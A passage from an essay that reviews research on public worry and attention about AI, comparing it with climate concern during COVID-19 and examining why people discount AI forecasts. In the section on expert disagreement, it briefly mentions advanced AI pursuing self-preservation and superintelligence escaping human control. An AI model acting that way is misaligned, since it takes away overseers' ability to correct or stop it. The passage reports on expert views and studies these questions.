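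The psychologist Elke Weber applied the idea to public issues, at first to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. In *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk*, Weber (2006) asked why the public and its officials worried so much less about global warming than climate scientists did. She argued that feelings such as fear move people to act, and that global warming didn't frighten them. Frightening them more might help, but she warned that it could also lower their concern about other important risks.

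Hansen, Marx and Weber had already looked for such a trade-off among Argentine farmers. *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making* (2004) describes a planning exercise in which 14 farmers from the Pampas used past climate records to choose crops for an imaginary twelve-field farm. They then received a forecast of a very dry spring and chose again. Both times they rated how worried they were about four things, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (extremely).

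| Source of worry | Before the forecast | After the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Weather and climate | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Cost of seed, fertiliser and other inputs | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| Crop prices at harvest | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| Total | 28.9 | 31.3 |

Farmers' worry about politics fell by half a point, although the researchers had told them that the political situation was the same. Farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with a correlation of about −0.5 in both rounds. Hansen and colleagues saw this as some evidence that people have "only so much worry to spend".

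The evidence is thin. With 14 people, a correlation of that size would turn up by chance 7 to 9 percent of the time, and the fall in political worry was significant only at the 10 percent level. No control group rated its worries twice without seeing a forecast, so part of the fall could have come from answering the same question again. Total worry also rose by 2.4 points, which is a bigger problem for the hypothesis because a fixed pool should stay the same size. Worry about input costs rose too, by twice as much as worry about the climate.

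### Worry, attention and government time

Suppose a war breaks out, and Dana, the invented billing clerk whose father got a call from a cloned voice, starts following it closely. The war could push AI aside in three ways, which people often treat as one.

Worry is a finite pool only if becoming more worried about one risk, such as a war, makes people less worried about another, such as AI. To test this, researchers need to ask the same people about an old risk before and after a new one appears. The hypothesis gains support if the people who become most worried about the new risk become less worried about the old one, and loses support if their worry about the old risk holds steady or rises.

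Alternatively, Dana might stop reading and talking about AI because the war takes up her time, yet still answer "very" when a pollster asks how worried she is about it. That would be limited attention, and a drop in posts, searches or news stories about the old risk when the new one arrives would be evidence for it. Evidence against it would be people taking the time from sport or celebrity news instead and continuing to follow both risks. Gallup's open question is closer to a measure of attention than of worry, because someone who names the war may not go on to name anything else.

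Finally, a committee might cancel a hearing on AI to hold one on the war, whatever Dana thinks. If government agendas have limited room, the war should leave AI with fewer hearings, bills and staff, and less money, than it would otherwise have had. If officials added hearings or hired staff to cover both, the limit would not have constrained them. This claim is the hardest to test because nobody can observe what the committee would have done without the war.

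What campaigners should do depends on whether worry itself is limited or only attention. If worry is limited, every successful warning about AI makes people less worried about something else. If only attention is limited, people remain worried about risks they aren't thinking about, and a striking event could quickly bring those risks back to mind.

### Climate concern during COVID-19

The pandemic was a good test because it gave almost everyone a large new worry at the same time. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 2,777 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019, with quotas for age, sex, region, education and past votes, and a second survey of 1,858 of them in June 2020, three months into lockdown.

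Respondents' views of climate change barely moved. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious it was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, less than a tenth of the usual spread between people's answers. Respondents became very slightly more convinced on four of five questions about whether climate change was real and caused by humans. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent COVID-19. Among respondents in the United Kingdom alone, 42 percent chose climate change and 43 percent COVID-19.

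Attention changed much more. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million tweets sent from the United Kingdom. The share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 percent in the year to February 2020 to 0.064 percent from March to August 2020. It was lower in every month of the pandemic period than in any month of the year before. Extra tweets about the pandemic explain little of this drop. Tweets containing "covid" made up 1.5 percent of the total, and adding that many to an otherwise unchanged stream would have lowered the climate share only to 0.143 percent.

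One weakness of the survey is that it asked how serious and how real people thought climate change was, not how worried they felt. Another is that school strikes, Extinction Rebellion protests and Australian wildfires took place between the two rounds, and could have raised concern while the pandemic lowered it. Evensen and colleagues found no significant relationship between having heard of these events and a change in how serious people thought climate change was.

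*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) surveyed people in the United States, Italy and China about their worry and attention. As worry about COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. A 2020 conference poster from the same project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, describes about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles, collected between December 2019 and August 2020. When individuals became more worried about COVID-19, they tended to become more worried about climate change too, the opposite of what a fixed pool of worry would produce. Worry about terrorism also rose with COVID-19 cases. Some people saw climate change and the pandemic as related, but Sisco and colleagues found that this didn't fully explain the result. One possibility is that anxiety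 about one threat makes others seem more threatening.

Other platforms show the same drop in attention. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, counted every link that people in the United States shared on Facebook between August 2019 and December 2020. Sharing of climate stories fell by 80 percent in the spring of 2020. It recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts, then dropped again. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* found fewer tweets about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher, even though more people were using Twitter each day.

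The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the wording of tweets. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) used three standard word lists to measure emotion in nearly 24 million posts about climate change from 2018 to 2022. The posts expressed less fear and anxiety when COVID-19 surged, after controlling for news coverage, natural disasters and political events. The effect was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years.

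The surveys and the tweets may be compatible. A survey question about climate change makes people think about it, briefly restoring the attention that the pandemic had taken away. Surveys could then find steady worry even if people spent less of the day worrying, which the tweets would reflect. The tweets also don't come from a fixed group of people, so if the most anxious users switched to posting about the virus, the remaining climate tweets would sound calmer even if no one had become less worried about the climate.

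On balance, the evidence favours limited attention over limited worry. Attention to climate change fell by half or more in several large datasets, while worry held steady or rose in surveys that followed the same people. But these results come from one crisis and one old, familiar issue. Evensen and colleagues suggested that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry, and noted that the 2008 recession seemed to displace concern about it. Concern about advanced AI is newer than concern about climate change was in 2008, so it may be easier to displace.

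### Do warnings of catastrophe lower concern about present harms?

In the debate about AI, critics usually raise the hypothesis as an accusation that talk of human extinction draws concern away from the harms AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, deepfakes and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

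Three groups of participants each read five headlines with their opening lines, about either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines differed in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

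The table gives the effect of reading about existential risk, in points on the rating scale. An asterisk marks a result that stayed significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. They had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, three or four would be expected to look significant by chance.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
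| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing one. It didn't make them think AI less capable of causing immediate harms, and in Study 1 it made them think AI more capable of causing those too. The strongest evidence for the critics is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. Study 3 repeated the question with more people and found a small rise that could easily be due to chance. Its figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a drop of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

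People in Study 3 also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and that immediate harms were more likely, regardless of which headlines they had read. Those ratings are from 2024, before the AI break-ins of summer 2026, so the difference may be smaller now.

These experiments test whether worry is limited, or something close to that, but not whether attention is. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could score one high without lowering another. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank risks, but their article concentrates on the separate ratings. Participants read five headlines once, whereas the critics object to years of coverage. A better test of attention would ask people some weeks later, without prompting, which AI problems came to mind.

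News coverage gives a rough idea of how large the effect on attention could be. Only 7 percent of the articles about AI's harms that Allaham and colleagues studied were about existential risk. If those articles had covered present harms instead, coverage of present harms would have been about 8 percent larger.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

The critics' main complaint is about money, laws and who gets a hearing, which survey experiments can't measure. Legislators have taken it seriously. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords concluded that apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it couldn't rule out catastrophe.

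Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from articles and interviews by critics, including a 2023 editorial in Nature:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI. Technology executives come to dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation. AI companies steer public discussion toward the future. Politicians concentrate on laws about future AI.
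2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. On investment, they note that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation for both the investment and the warnings. On executives, they reply that tobacco and energy companies also gained great influence over policy while playing risks down.

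Their case is weaker on how companies frame the debate. They cite OpenAI whistleblowers who alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety, which seems odd for a company that wants to advertise danger. But a company could both advertise danger and suppress warnings, since a warning about a product it already sells could do it serious harm, while talk of machines that don't exist yet does it little.

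The examples of legislation that Uuk's group gives point against the critics. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples show that politicians did not ignore present harms in 2023 and 2024, but they don't show how much more politicians might otherwise have done. The group is not neutral, since Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Its members concede that there could be some distraction, because the two kinds of risk can call for different measures. Removing bias from training data, for example, may do little to prevent a catastrophe.

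The second premise depends on whether attention to AI is a fixed amount. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that interest in AI ethics, and funding for it, held steady or grew while talk of existential risk increased. This doesn't settle the question, because attention to AI as a whole was growing very fast. Imagine a regulator with ten staff working on AI, eight of them on present harms. A few years later it has 40, and 20 of them work on present harms. Defenders of the warnings about catastrophe could point out that the number has more than doubled, and critics that the share has dropped from 80 to 50 percent. Who is right depends on how many staff the regulator would have had without the warnings. If it would have had 40 anyway, the warnings shifted staff away from present harms. If it would have had only 12, the warnings increased the staff working on both. A trade-off should be easier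 to see once budgets for AI stop growing.

Even if attention to present harms and attention to extreme risks were proven to trade off, that wouldn't show that present harms should take priority. In a reply to Nature's editorial, Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before we can safely ignore it. For a threat to the whole species, Price suggested a crude upper limit of about one in 10 million, the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight. By that standard, critics would have to be extraordinarily confident that the danger is not real before ignoring it. The principle can establish that a risk deserves some attention, but not how much, and Price agreed that limited time and money force choices. Price thought the best response was for one community to work on both kinds of risk, since decisions about today's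 systems constrain later ones.

### Do prices, war and distrust leave room for AI?

Prices and war don't seem to have used up Americans' worry. Both were leading concerns in autumn 2026, when 73 percent of adults told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The figure might be higher in calmer times, and war could affect worry differently from a pandemic. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, cites evidence that worry about climate change falls during armed conflicts, although it calls the evidence for a finite pool mixed. Pollsters could check whether concern about AI rises in calmer times by repeating Quinnipiac's question once the war with Iran has faded from the news.

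Prices and war probably reduce how often AI comes to mind, but not by enough to explain why it ranks so low. If they suppressed mentions of AI by 80 percent, as much as the pandemic suppressed climate stories on Facebook, Gallup's 1 percent for technology would be 5 percent without them. If the effect were closer to the drop in British tweets, it would be a little over 2 percent. These are rough estimates, since sharing a link is not the same as naming a national problem, but both are well below September's 10 percent for immigration. When economic worries eased in July, mentions of immigration rose but mentions of technology did not.

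Distrust of government affects attention to AI differently than a war does. A war can end, but complaints about the government stay near the top of Gallup's list. They are also relevant to AI, because many people trust neither party to handle it. Some of these people may see AI as one more thing the government will get wrong, and they would name the government, not AI, if a pollster asked about the country's biggest problem.

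Worry about one risk can also increase worry about another when people see the two as connected. Sisco and colleagues found that Twitter and news attention to the economy and unemployment rose with attention to COVID-19, presumably because the pandemic was putting people out of work. A recession that people blamed on interest rates would probably make them think even less about AI, but if they blamed it on AI, worry about jobs would give them a reason to name AI as a concern.

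## Why people discount forecasts, and whether they are right to

News coverage and competing worries affect how often people think about AI, but they don't explain how people respond to a forecast they have heard. Someone can read that AI will transform the economy by 2030, remember it, and keep training for the same job and voting on the same issues. They may not believe the forecast, or they may believe it but expect the effects to fall on others, or see nothing useful they could do about it.

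### Distrust, old promises and public disagreement

People have an obvious reason to doubt a forecast when the forecaster gains from being believed. AI company leaders raise money on predictions of what their systems will do, and in a Quinnipiac poll, most Americans said they had little or no trust in these leaders. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that salesmanship has been part of the field from the start. By Bender's account, John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project because he needed a label that would tie together a varied set of problems and appeal to a funder.

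Past predictions are another reason to be wary. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. People who remember that prediction, or Elon Musk's more recent date for AI overtaking any single human, may see the next date as another such promise.

Experts also contradict one another in public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, recounts that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Later that month, on the same podcast, the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation (Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Someone who heard both could conclude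 that nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive.

It is harder to show how much of the public's doubt comes from these causes. Distrust may lower belief in the benefits companies promise more than belief in the harms, since most Americans distrust the companies and still expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

### Distance, and the chatbot on the desk

According to construal-level theory, people think abstractly about events that are far in the future or will happen to strangers, and tend to react to them less strongly. Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?* reports a Pew survey of 11,004 American adults that fits this. Sixty-two percent expected AI to have a major impact on workers over twenty years, but only 28 percent expected a major impact on themselves. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found a similar split in the United States and Germany, where a majority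 saw digital technology as a major threat to employment and a quarter worried about their own prospects. Some of this gap may be justified, since retired people have no job for AI to affect.

People also seem to connect abstract forecasts only loosely. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) surveyed 1,026 Swedes in 2024. Twenty-eight percent expected AI that could do every type of job as well as humans, typically more than twenty years away, but 34 percent expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. The higher figure for superintelligence suggests that many respondents were reacting to separate images rather than thinking through one forecast, although a machine could escape control without being able to do every job.

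Job loss is the exception, as the public hardly seems to discount forecasts about it. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports that American workers see, on average, a 20 percent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. A few very frightened workers may pull that average up, but it is gloomier than the forecast of LEAP's experts, who expected white-collar employment to grow slightly by 2030.

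Everyday use of AI gives people another reason for doubt. When Patel forecast superintelligence by 2030, a reader who used AI daily at work commented that "this is not what I am seeing at all". In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel conceded that current AI is worse than humans at almost everything, and that GPT-6 could solve a Millennium Prize problem but couldn't replace Patel's video editor. Most people's work is closer to video editing than to mathematics. Dana, the invented billing clerk whose hospital software keeps crashing, is right about the software, but she can learn little from it about how fast the best systems are improving.

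In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) tested how using generative AI affects people's attitudes in an experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults. Those who used it felt no more at risk than the others and liked the technology better, but they were more supportive of progressive social policy. The experiment used 2024 tools, and a more capable system might frighten people more.

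### What happens when people read a forecast

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more about AI replacing workers when the predicted date is earlier. They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Each of three groups read that experts expected AI to become able to replace people in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, with a date of 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth, a control group, got no timeline. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that earlier dates generally didn't increase concern about job loss, or support for universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. The three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but no more supportive of these policies.

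UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) found that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggested that people may have found it more credible than a forecast of imminent disruption. If so, a forecaster who announces a very early date could lose more in credibility than they gain in urgency. But Menon and Zhang acknowledged that they hadn't tested the forecasts' credibility, and one significant result among several comparisons could be chance. Respondents who doubted the earliest date, 2026, were right to, since that year has come and AI has not replaced the teachers and nurses mentioned in the text.

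Expert estimates don't change people's expectations much either. In another experiment, American and Japanese respondents read an expert estimate that generative AI would replace either 14 or 47 percent of jobs. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that respondents moved their own estimates toward the expert figure by about 0.03 points for each point of difference. At that rate, someone who expected AI to replace 10 percent of jobs and then read 47 percent would move to about 11. Japanese workers who saw the higher estimate became more willing to use generative AI at work, so a forecast can change people's plans while barely changing their expectations.

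Information can also calm people down. Arntz and colleagues gave respondents scientific findings on how automation was likely to affect the labour market, and their concern fell. Support for policies rose or fell depending on what people had believed beforehand.

Political statements had more effect than dates did. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some of them read a fictitious politician's statement about automation and AI. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, a balanced one raised it by 4 points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. These statements also promised policies, such as protecting workers, whereas Menon and Zhang's texts gave only a prediction. People may find it easier to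 respond to a proposal than to a date. It is also easier to agree that politicians should intervene than to support a universal basic income.

A longer argument can shift beliefs substantially, at least among people who choose to listen to one. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of an hour-long event at Harvard about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50 to about 70 percent. Nine of the 15 who had known little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. This audience was far from typical, since AI researchers who answered a similar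 question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent.

*The As-If Machine* (2026) tried to reduce psychological distance directly in an experiment with 1,007 people. Some of them worked with an AI on a story about their own future, in which they had to wait 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. According to the paper's title, such stories "make distant policy risks feel close". Whether they would do the same for forecasts about AI is an open question, and Menon and Zhang point to wider research showing that making a risk feel closer doesn't necessarily increase support for policies against it.

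### The sense that nothing can be done

Some people may believe a forecast but see no way to act on it. In a survey by Battiston and colleagues, 64 percent of the people who were shown no statement wanted politicians to intervene, and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition. Across the whole sample, almost 43 percent said they intended to sign, but only about 3 percent did so when the survey gave them a link to Change.org at the end. They could have thought signing was pointless, or they could have been tired of answering questions.

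If people feel powerless, they have some reason to. Battiston and colleagues found that AI and automation barely featured in party platforms in Europe or the United States, so voters who wanted action had few politicians to support. They think the parties may be avoiding the subject on purpose. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition, and reading any statement tended to bring opposing views closer, which doesn't help a party looking for an issue that divides voters. The data predate the 2026 midterms, when data centers became a voting issue for many Americans.

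### Is the doubt reasonable?

The argument for discounting forecasts of transformative AI is that they come from sources with a vested interest, that they conflict with one another, and that laypeople can't check them. Each claim is partly true, but they don't justify doubting every forecast equally.

A forecaster who has a stake in the prediction does deserve less weight, and Bayes' rule shows how much less. Suppose Dana gives a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, to AI doing most office work by 2035. She thinks an AI chief executive would predict this 90 percent of the time if it were going to happen and 60 percent of the time if it weren't, because the prediction attracts investors either way. Hearing the prediction therefore multiplies her odds by 90/60, or 1.5, which raises her estimate to about 14 percent. If she heard it instead from someone with no stake, who would make it 90 percent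 of the time if it were true and 15 percent if it weren't, her odds would go up sixfold and her estimate would rise to 40 percent.

The expectations of people without a stake therefore matter most. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in every group, from academic economists to AI company staff, expected substantial advances in AI capabilities by 2030. The same respondents expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, which is above the usual official and private forecasts of 1.7 to 2 percent but far from a new industrial revolution. Disinterested forecasters thus agree with the companies about capabilities but not about the economy. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* objects that such respondents may not have thought hard about AI and growth, and gives more weight to trends in benchmarks and revenue. Revenue is good evidence that customers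 find AI useful, but weaker evidence of how fast a whole economy can reorganise around it.

Conflicting forecasts are a reason to be uncertain about AI, but not to expect little from it. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. When they paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions, the two contradicted each other in 82 percent of pairs about existential risk, compared with 37 percent for jobs. But the two sides rarely disagreed about current facts. Yann LeCun, who thinks the risk is manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks control is impossible in the long run, agree on the present state of the technology. They differ on how fast it will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* similarly found that experts disagreed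 about the economy mainly because they expected highly capable AI to affect it differently, and less because they expected such AI at different times. Experts who argue about AI are therefore not necessarily arguing about whether it is improving quickly.

How researchers word the question adds to the apparent conflict. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which AI researchers gave timelines 57 percent shorter when asked in what year the chance would reach a given level than when asked what the chance would be by a given year. A date thirty years away under the second wording would be about thirteen years away under the first. That is a good reason not to take any single date literally.

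Even sceptical expert forecasts are some way above zero. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, put it above 50 percent. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, who fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Seventy-eight percent still agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI would pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation, so an expert's opinion on catastrophe may rest on little familiarity with the arguments.

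Laypeople can't judge an argument about automated AI research, but they can check how earlier forecasts turned out, much as people rely on a weather service without studying meteorology. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. Forecasters expected a top score of 40 percent on FrontierMath, and the best was 40.7. They expected 60 percent on a test of computer use, where the result was 72.6, and their forecast for a hacking test was 20 points too low. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that forecasters in the same exercise underestimated growth in AI revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters, who have no particular stake in AI, underestimated its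 progress most in the institute's 2022 tournament.

Unlike Simon's forecasts, recent ones that proved wrong have mostly underestimated progress, which weakens the case for discounting new forecasts because old ones failed. Heavy discounting is much easier to defend for forecasts of economic transformation, whose dates haven't arrived yet.

### Will institutions set the pace?

People can doubt rapid transformation without doubting the technology. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (10 November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They criticise people who think superintelligence will sweep such obstacles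 away, including many AI chief executives, and also people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They would instead ask how to make drug testing faster. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so their view leaves room for very large changes over a longer period.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test as models improve.

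Three days later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) announced a change of mind in the other direction. Earlier in the year Patel had thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away, but now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2024 models could solve hardly any high-school competition problems, and two years later one had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is good at, because a lab can measure whether a change makes training more efficient, and a machine can try a great many changes. Anthropic also reported that Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent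 in February. Anthropic has a stake in this claim, but METR's outside assessment of the company points the same way.

One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that a system can't game. Patel answered that some existing measures track general ability, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

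Patel's forecast is mainly about what AI will be able to do, and the argument about institutions is mainly about what happens afterwards, so both could be right. Expert-level AI could arrive in 2030, and hospitals could take another decade to reorganise around it. The clearer conflict is over whether AI can do open-ended research, which further rounds of the paper-writing test should help to settle. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes the point about institutions, arguing that advanced AI would not be slow to spread. Even if institutions are slow, that is a poor reason to wait, because hospitals and schools that need ten years to adapt have to start well before the pressure arrives.

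### What a 10 percent belief justifies

Dana can discount the forecasts heavily and still have reason to prepare. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will eliminate her job within five years, which would cost her $40,000 in wages. A $1,500 evening course would qualify her for other work and halve that loss.

| | Expected loss from AI | Cost of course | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
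| No course | 0.10 × $40,000 = $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| Course | 0.10 × $20,000 = $2,000 | $1,500 | $3,500 |

The course is worth taking even though there is a 90 percent chance that she will never need it. Its expected saving exceeds its price at any probability above 7.5 percent (0.075 × $20,000 = $1,500). A $6,000 programme that removed the whole loss would be worth buying only at a probability above 15 percent. If she cuts her estimate from 50 to 10 percent, the programme is no longer worth buying, but the course still is. If she ignores the risk, she is in effect setting the probability at zero, and would buy neither.

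The same reasoning applies to governments, which may face losses they cannot reverse. People who disagree about the odds can therefore agree on inexpensive measures. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) lists developer transparency and independent audits among the steps both camps support. Erdil and Kokotajlo likewise agreed that society needs a plan, though their probabilities differed by at least thirty percentage points.

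The hardest number to estimate is how much the preparation would help. Dana can't be sure that the course would lead to work that AI couldn't also do. If she thinks it would reduce her loss by only a tenth, it isn't worth $1,500 until the probability of that loss reaches 37.5 percent. People who hear a forecast and do nothing may doubt that preparing would help more than they doubt the forecast.

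## Climate change: decades of expert warning

Climate scientists, long before AI insiders, warned of a large change that most people couldn't yet see. On 23 June 1988 James Hansen, a NASA climatologist, told a Senate committee that the greenhouse effect was already warming the Earth. He saw a 1 percent chance that he was wrong to blame greenhouse gases, according to the 1988 news story, which the Associated Press (2018) republished. In September 2026, after 38 years of further warnings, 1 percent of Americans told Gallup that the environment, pollution or climate change was the country's most important problem, the same share that named computers and technology.

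### Attention from 1988 to 2026

Hansen was careful about what the evidence could support. He told the senators that nobody could blame that summer's drought and heat wave on global warming, though such events would become more common. According to a transcript from the Pulitzer Center, he said some finer patterns in the data were "at best just beginning to emerge".

Hansen's forecast has held up well. State of the Planet (2018), a Columbia University news site, quotes the journalist Justin Gillis, who called the temperature forecast "not flawless" but the warning "entirely on target". Hansen's models had assumed that countries would keep emitting certain refrigerant gases, which governments then agreed to control.

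American concern has risen and fallen several times since. The table shows the share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about global warming in selected years and the share who named any economic problem in the open question asked that March. The worry figures for the first three years come from The Journalist's Resource's *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, and the rest come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

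| Year | Worried a great deal about global warming | Named an economic problem |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 26% | 47% |
| 2007 | 41% | 20% |
| 2010 | 28% | 66% |
| 2011 | 25% | 72% |
| 2017 | 45% | 26% |
| 2020 | 46% | 13% |
| 2026 | 44% | 32% |

Worry about the climate tended to be high when few people named the economy. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.86, which probably exaggerates the link because most of these years are notable highs or lows. This fits Evensen and colleagues' remark that the 2008 recession seemed to displace climate concern, although the pandemic later did not. Concern has become less sensitive to the economy. In March 2025, 38 percent of Americans named an economic problem, and at least four in ten still worried a great deal about global warming.

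Salience never came close to those levels. In the autumn of 2021, 3 to 4 percent of Americans named the environment or climate as the top problem, according to Gallup (2021). A prompted question gives higher figures but a similar decline. In Research!America's *In your opinion, which of the following are the most serious issues* (2026), which asked people to pick three issues from a list, 28.1 percent chose climate change in 2023 and 14.5 percent in 2026. "Political conflict" fell from over 20 percent to zero in the same table, which suggests that the list changed, so some of the drop for climate may be due to that change.

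British attention rose higher and fell further. In November 2021, as Glasgow hosted the COP26 climate summit, four in ten Britons named the environment or climate as an important issue. That was a record for the polling firm Ipsos MORI and 16 points more than in October, the Morning Star newspaper reported. By January 2026 the figure was 7 percent, and only 2 percent put the issue first (Ipsos (2026)). Ipsos' *Immigration remains Britain's biggest issue* (2026) reports that the share naming it recovered to 13 percent in August, five points up on July. Guber, discussed below, cites research that calls the Republicans an anomaly among the world's conservative parties, so the British decline suggests that attention can fade without an American-style party split.

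British polling also shows how much results depend on the question asked. In April 2026, 54 percent of British adults selected climate change and the environment as an important issue facing the country, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026). Respondents could choose many issues, and the eight most common answers add up to 529 percent, so the average person chose more than five.

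### What moved American concern

In *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) tried to explain why American concern rose and fell between January 2002 and December 2010. Pollsters had asked different questions at irregular times, so the researchers combined 74 surveys into one quarterly index, using a method devised by the political scientist James Stimson. The method tracks changes in the answers to each question over time and pools them. If worry rises from 40 to 44 percent on one question and from 30 to 33 percent on another, each has risen by a tenth, so the index also rises by a tenth.

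They then tested five possible influences: extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, campaigning by advocates on both sides, and cues from political leaders. The cues included press statements by members of Congress, votes on climate bills and the number of hearings. The analysis also controlled for unemployment, economic output, oil prices and war deaths.

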